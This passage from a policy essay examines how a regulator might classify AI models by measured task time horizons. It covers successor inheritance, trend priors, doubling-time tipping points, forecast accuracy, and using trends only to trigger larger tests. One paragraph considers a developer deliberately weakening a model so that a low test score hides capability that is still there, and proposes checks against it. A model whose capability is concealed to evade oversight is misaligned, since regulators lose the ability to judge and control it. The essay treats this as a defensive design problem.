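It would be safer to base entry on the newest model's own result, with no delay, and to use either smoothing or a waiting period for exit, but not both. A waiting period is easier to explain because the published horizon is still the one the test produced. Smoothing uses the size of each result as well as whether it is above or below the limit, so it can reach a decision with fewer tests if the assumed growth rate is right.

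### Does the class belong to a model or a product line?

Hysteresis works only if each version inherits the previous version's class, so the law has to define which models count as successors. If the definition depended on product names, a developer could leave the stricter class by renaming its next model. A definition based on training history, like the EU's rule on shared pre-training runs, would be harder to avoid, though it would miss a new version of the same product that came from a new pre-training run.

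Banking law applies inheritance more broadly. Under the ECB rules, if a banking group as a whole meets the size criterion, every supervised bank in it counts as significant. This makes sense for assets, which add up across a group, but not for time horizons. A developer's large model does not make its small one more capable. Inheritance should therefore be a presumption that a developer can rebut with evidence about the new model.

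There is a good case for letting a distilled successor leave the stricter class without a waiting period, as a bank can after selling a large division. The developer would have to document that the model is smaller and was trained separately, and the model would have to pass the exit test on its own results. With a 4-hour cutoff, a model with a true horizon of 2 hours would pass 97.5% of the time, and one with a true horizon of 3 hours would pass 79% of the time. The larger model would stay in the stricter class.

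A deliberately weakened model needs closer scrutiny because it may share nearly all its parameters with its predecessor, so a low score could mean that the ability is hidden rather than gone. The developer should have to show that the test used the same tools and token allowance as before. The regulator should also check whether modest retraining restores the old performance. If it brings the horizon back to 12 hours, the model belongs in the stricter class, at least when users can retrain it or the developer could easily reverse the change.

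Any exemption should be reviewed. The ECB can leave a bank that meets the criteria under national supervision because of "particular circumstances", but the rules require it to interpret that phrase strictly and review the exemption at least once a year. For AI models, a review after every significant update would be more useful than an annual one.

### Fast and slow model lines

Chance reversals are rare in lines that improve quickly. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is how long a frontier line would take to go from a 4-hour exit cutoff to an 8-hour entry cutoff. If one version is exactly at 8 hours, a successor released seven months later would be at about 31 hours and would measure below 8 hours less than once in 10,000 tests. Hysteresis would make almost no difference to such a line, but delaying entry could do a lot of harm.

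A line that gains only 0.2 doublings per release would go from 8 hours to 9.2, and the second model's measured horizon would fall below the limit about 35% of the time. Small models built to a fixed running cost and models from developers with little compute may improve this slowly. A line whose horizon doubles every two years takes two years to go from 4 to 8 hours. With a release every seven months, its class could change by chance at three or four tests during that time.

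## Does a trend prior put a forecast in place of evidence?

In the invented case, the new model clears the limit only if the regulator adds a forecast to its test result. If horizons double every seven months, the prior is centred on 4 hours and the combined estimate is 4.9 hours (3.0 to 7.9), so the model clears the limit. With the same test data and the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, the prior is centred on 7.7 hours and the estimate is 6.8 hours (4.2 to 11.1), so the model stays in the stricter class. The losing side, whether the developer or the public, could fairly object that a belief about the AI industry, rather than anything the model did, had decided the case.

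### How small a change in the growth rate changes the class?

Let *D* be the doubling time in months. The predecessor's 2 hours is 1 on the log2 scale, so the prior's centre is 1 + 7/*D*. With a between-version spread of 0.5 doublings, the model clears if

$$0.49\times 2.585+0.51\left(1+\frac{7}{D}\right)+0.70<3,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad D>6.8 .$$

The assumed seven months is only 3% above this tipping point. METR describes its long-run trend as a doubling every seven months, but its exact figure is 196 days, or 6.4 months. With a doubling time of 196 days, the interval ends at 8.2 hours and the model does not clear, so rounding to seven months is enough to change the model's class.

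| Growth rate | Doubling time | Prediction | Combined estimate | Upper end of interval | Probability of 8 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 7 months | 4 h | 4.9 h | 7.9 h | 2% |
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 4.2 h | 5.0 h | 8.2 h | 3% |
| Models since 2023, original suite | 165 days | 4.9 h | 5.4 h | 8.8 h | 6% |
| Models since 2023, larger suite | 131 days | 6.2 h | 6.1 h | 9.9 h | 14% |
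| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 7.7 h | 6.8 h | 11.1 h | 26% |
| Models since 2024, larger suite | 89 days | 10.6 h | 8.0 h | 13.0 h | 50% |

In the last two rows, the prior raises the probability that the model is at or above the limit above the 21% estimated from its own test alone. A developer who asked for a trend prior hoping for a narrower interval could end up worse off.

The new model's result of 6 hours cannot show which rate is right, because it lies between the 4 hours predicted by the seven-month rate and the 7.7 hours predicted by the 3.6-month rate. That result is only 1.2 times as probable under the 3.6-month rate as under the seven-month rate. A regulator who considered the two rates equally likely before the test would afterwards put the chance of a horizon of 8 hours or more at about 15%, which is far too high to clear the model.

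These figures also treat the predecessor's 2 hours as exact. If the regulator allows for the error in that measurement, the model clears only if horizons double more slowly than once every 16 months. None of the rates in the table is close to that.

### How well have trend forecasts done?

METR's published doubling time fell from seven months in March 2025 to 131 days in January 2026 and 3.6 months in November. Part of the drop came from measuring the trend over later years. The seven-month figure was an average since 2019, and METR's original report had already noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Part also came from the larger task suite, which shortened the estimate for models released since 2023 but hardly changed the estimate since 2019.

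A regulator choosing a trend prior in the spring of 2025 would probably have used the headline doubling time of seven months. The table compares that trend with what METR measured afterwards, using release dates and horizons from the larger suite.

| Step | Measured growth (doublings) | Predicted at 7 months | Predicted at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
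| o3 to GPT-5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The seven-month rate predicted too short a horizon in all four cases, which makes false clearance more likely. It was off by 0.6 doublings on average, so the newer model's measured horizon was typically about one and a half times the prediction. The 3.6-month rate fits much better, but nobody had published it when these models came out, and their results were part of the evidence that growth had sped up.

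Individual forecasters have had trouble too. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 15 hours as the 20th percentile and 40 hours as the 80th. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, but Cotra raised the forecast in case the recent speed-up was real. Seven weeks later, after the estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the forecast "much too conservative" and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours.

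By November, Kinniment and colleagues had measured public models at up to 27 hours. That is close to Cotra's January median and nearly two doublings below the March guess of 100 hours, so the forecast Cotra abandoned looks better than its replacement. But the 27 hours came from new, harder tasks, while the March guess was about tasks like those in the existing suite. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on that suite unreliable. The March guess may have been wrong, or the old tasks may have been easier for their length than the new ones. Nobody can tell which without a suite of the older kind of task that can measure 100-hour horizons.

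Combining results from the two suites is also misleading. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November is 1.2 doublings. If the 27-hour model came out between September and November, the doubling time is six to eight months, compared with the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported. An analyst who combined the measurements could therefore find a growth rate slow enough to clear the new model. A regulator that uses a trend needs to keep some tasks unchanged across suites and fit the trend only to comparable results.

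Cotra's January range also shows how uncertain a well-informed forecast can be. On the log2 scale, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings over eleven and a half months. If forecast errors grow in proportion to time, the standard deviation over seven months is 0.51 doublings, the spread at which the new model stops clearing. If they grow with the square root of time, it is 0.65 doublings, and the model doesn't clear. Cotra was forecasting the best model from any developer, and one developer's next release is probably harder to predict.

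### Rivals, official views and sudden changes

A trend prior makes a model's class depend partly on other companies' releases. Starting from the developer's own previous model only reduces the problem, because the growth rate is still estimated from all developers' frontier models. Suppose a competitor releases an unusually strong model a month before the regulator's decision, and the estimated doubling time falls from 7 months to 6.7. The developer's model then moves into the stricter class, although neither the model nor its results have changed. Leading developers would also gain a small advantage, since each strong release would make it harder for weaker competitors to stay out of the stricter class.

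The prediction also depends on the release date. With a 3.6-month doubling time, a model released 14 months after its developer's 2-hour model has a predicted horizon of about 30 hours. If the regulator kept the spread at 0.5 doublings, the new model's measured horizon would have to be under 46 minutes to clear, less than half its predecessor's. Widening the spread for longer gaps would make this result less absurd, but small developers with infrequent releases would still face the highest predictions.

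A trend prior also raises a problem of legitimacy, because the regulator would have to adopt an official view on how fast AI is improving, and informed people disagree about this. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, and it warns that the speed-up may not extend to other work. Naam compares an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026 with OpenAI's figures for real work inside the company, which imply about 12 minutes. Naam also argues that the real-work figure is growing much more slowly. By contrast, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts in November to expect much faster progress. All of them now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, whereas the most bullish had previously given even odds of that happening before 2029.

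The result also depends on which field the trend comes from. METR found in 2025 that horizons in software and reasoning were doubling every two to six months, while self-driving horizons were doubling about every 20 months. The new model would be cleared easily at the self-driving rate but not at any of the software rates. A statute that defined its tasks would mostly settle which trend to use, but a suite that mixed software with other work would need its own trend. According to Newsroom America, Matt Putz of METR expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for tasks that are hard to check.

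Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement. Without such a scale, one can't say whether AI is improving exponentially. This is a good reason for a regulator not to present a doubling time as the speed of AI progress. It is less damaging to the prior, which only has to predict a model's result on a particular set of tasks. Results can still follow a predictable trend on a scale with uneven spacing, but the trend may not last when models reach a part of the scale where the spacing changes, as Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

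*How to game the METR plot* goes further, arguing that steady doubling follows almost automatically from the logistic curve, because METR mainly adds models that it expects to advance the frontier and developers are trying to improve on similar tasks. That can't be the whole explanation, since the estimated rate has nearly doubled, and the rate is what changes the new model's class. But METR's selection of models does limit what the trend can predict about ordinary releases.

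Finally, the trend may change just when the decision matters most. If time horizons now double every seven months and growth sped up by the factor of 1.3 to 3 that METR considers plausible for progress at Anthropic, they would double every 2.3 to 5.4 months. The new model would not be cleared at any rate in that range, but a regulator still using seven months would be clearing models based on an outdated rate.

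Evidence of such a change may also be secret. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but if an official growth rate relied on the same evidence, a competitor placed in the stricter class could not examine it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a regulator with full access could struggle to defend a single rate.

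### Do the replies answer the objections?

Supporters of a trend prior can correctly point out that an estimate without one also rests on modelling choices. These choices can matter as much as the trend. Using a common slope moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 by about half a doubling. Changing the trend's doubling time from seven months to 3.6 moves the new model's estimate by the same amount.

However, the choices behind an unpooled estimate apply equally to every model, regardless of release date. A trend prior keeps those choices and adds another assumption. The doubling time is also not stable enough here. It changed by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, but 10% either side of seven months is a range of 6.3 to 7.7 months, which includes the tipping point.

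A better reply is that the regulator can check a short-range prediction after every release, unlike a forecast of AI in 2035. It would publish the whole predicted distribution before the test and score it afterwards, for example with the log score,

$$S=-\tfrac12\log(2\pi V)-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2V},$$

where *μ* is the predicted value, *y* the measured one and *V* the variance that the forecast gives for the measurement, including test error. Higher scores are better. The second term penalises a wrong prediction, and the first penalises a forecaster for making the distribution needlessly wide. On average, a forecaster gets the best score by stating the distribution that it really expects, which is what makes this a proper scoring rule. The regulator could compare the trend with simple alternatives, such as assuming that the new model matches its predecessor.

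Scoring would eventually have shown that the seven-month rate was wrong, but not quickly. With the invented case's error and scatter, the four steps in the earlier table are only about five times as probable at 3.6 months as at seven, even though the slower rate was wrong in the same direction every time. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the ratio would be about nine. Starting from scratch, with releases seven months apart, it would take about four releases, or more than two years, for the evidence to favour the correct rate by 20 to 1. Pooling several developers' releases would speed this up, provided they shared a growth rate. Until then, the regulator would be using a prior whose record was too short to justify it.

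The regulator could also publish both intervals, 3 to 12 hours from the test alone and 3.0 to 7.9 hours with the trend, to show how much of the result came from the forecast. It could add plots of how well the curve fits, which Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading alongside time horizons. Readers need these plots most when a suite is running out of hard tasks, and Lee (2026) warned in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. Publishing both intervals would let a losing developer or a worried public see what to challenge, but a model gets only one class, and the regulator would still have to decide which interval should determine it.

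Reporting the tipping point is more useful, because a court or a minister can understand "This model clears only if horizons double more slowly than every 6.8 months" and compare it with the evidence. Here the comparison is unfavourable to the model. METR's 95% interval for its slowest trend, which starts in 2019, is 162 to 223 days, which includes the tipping point of about 208 days. The intervals for more recent years lie mostly or entirely below the tipping point, meaning faster growth.

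A cautious regulator might then require a model to clear at every plausible growth rate. The test alone clears models that measure under 4 hours. With the trend prior, the cutoff is also 4 hours if the doubling time is 4.4 months, and it is lower if the doubling time is shorter. As long as the plausible range includes shorter doubling times, as it certainly does now, using the prior under this rule can only make clearance harder.

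### Letting the trend act in one direction

A regulator could openly adopt that asymmetry by letting the trend trigger more testing or a stricter provisional class, but clearing a model only if the interval from its own test ended below 8 hours. The new model in the invented case would not clear at any growth rate, because its own interval extends to 12 hours. A model exactly at the limit would have at most a 2.5% chance of being falsely cleared, however wrong the forecast was. If the official growth rate were too slow, the regulator would lose the extra warning but would still have the ordinary test.

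If the regulator required both the test interval and the interval with the trend prior to end below 8 hours, a forecast would not replace evidence of safety, because the prior could only make clearance harder. The EU's presumption from training compute works in the same direction. The rule would not help the developer of a model that has fallen behind the trend, since a prediction that is too high could keep the model from clearing. The table shows how often such models would clear under this rule. In the third column, the prior starts from the developer's own 2-hour predecessor and uses the 3.6-month rate. In the last column, the prior has the same spread but is centred on a frontier of 16 hours.

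| True horizon | Own test only | With growth from own predecessor | With level taken from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h | 97.5% | 89% | 18% |
| 3 h | 79% | 53% | 2% |
| 4 h | 50% | 23% | 0.2% |
| 8 h | 2.5% | 0.4% | below 0.1% |

If the prior starts from the frontier's level, a model that had not improved on its 2-hour predecessor would be denied clearance more than 80% of the time. Its developer would then have to pay for the stricter class because other companies had built stronger models. Starting from the predecessor's level is much fairer, but it still cuts a 3-hour model's chance of clearing by a third, while lowering the false clearance rate at the limit from an already low 2.5% to 0.4%. That reduction seems worthwhile only if false clearance is extremely harmful.

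The drawback is much smaller if the regulator uses the trend only to decide whether to run a larger test, then classifies the model by that test's result alone. With twice as many independent tasks, the standard deviation falls from 0.51 to 0.36 doublings, and a model clears if its measured time horizon is under 4.9 hours. A 3-hour model would then clear 97.5% of the time and a 4-hour model 79% of the time, both more often than with the ordinary test, while a model at the limit would still be falsely cleared 2.5% of the time. The regulator can choose the larger test using the predecessor's result and the two release dates, before the new model attempts any tasks, so it need not correct for repeated looks at the data.

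The regulator still needs a rule for when to order the larger test. It might order one whenever the trend prior gives more than a 10% chance that the horizon is at or above the limit. In the invented case, that would mean any doubling time below about five months. A mistake in the growth rate would then lead to an unnecessary larger test, or to an ordinary test where a larger one would have been better, but it would not directly determine the class.

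Small developers are less able than large ones to afford a larger test, and they are more likely to have a model far behind the trend. Since other companies' progress creates the need for the extra testing, there is a good case for funding it with a levy on all developers in proportion to their size.

A provisional class also needs a deadline. If the regulator placed a model in the stricter class until it could run more tasks, and then never obtained those tasks, the forecast would have determined the class. The rule could instead use the ordinary test's result if no larger test had been run within, say, 60 days. A model that measured under 4 hours would then leave the stricter class, and one that measured 6 hours would stay there because of its own result.
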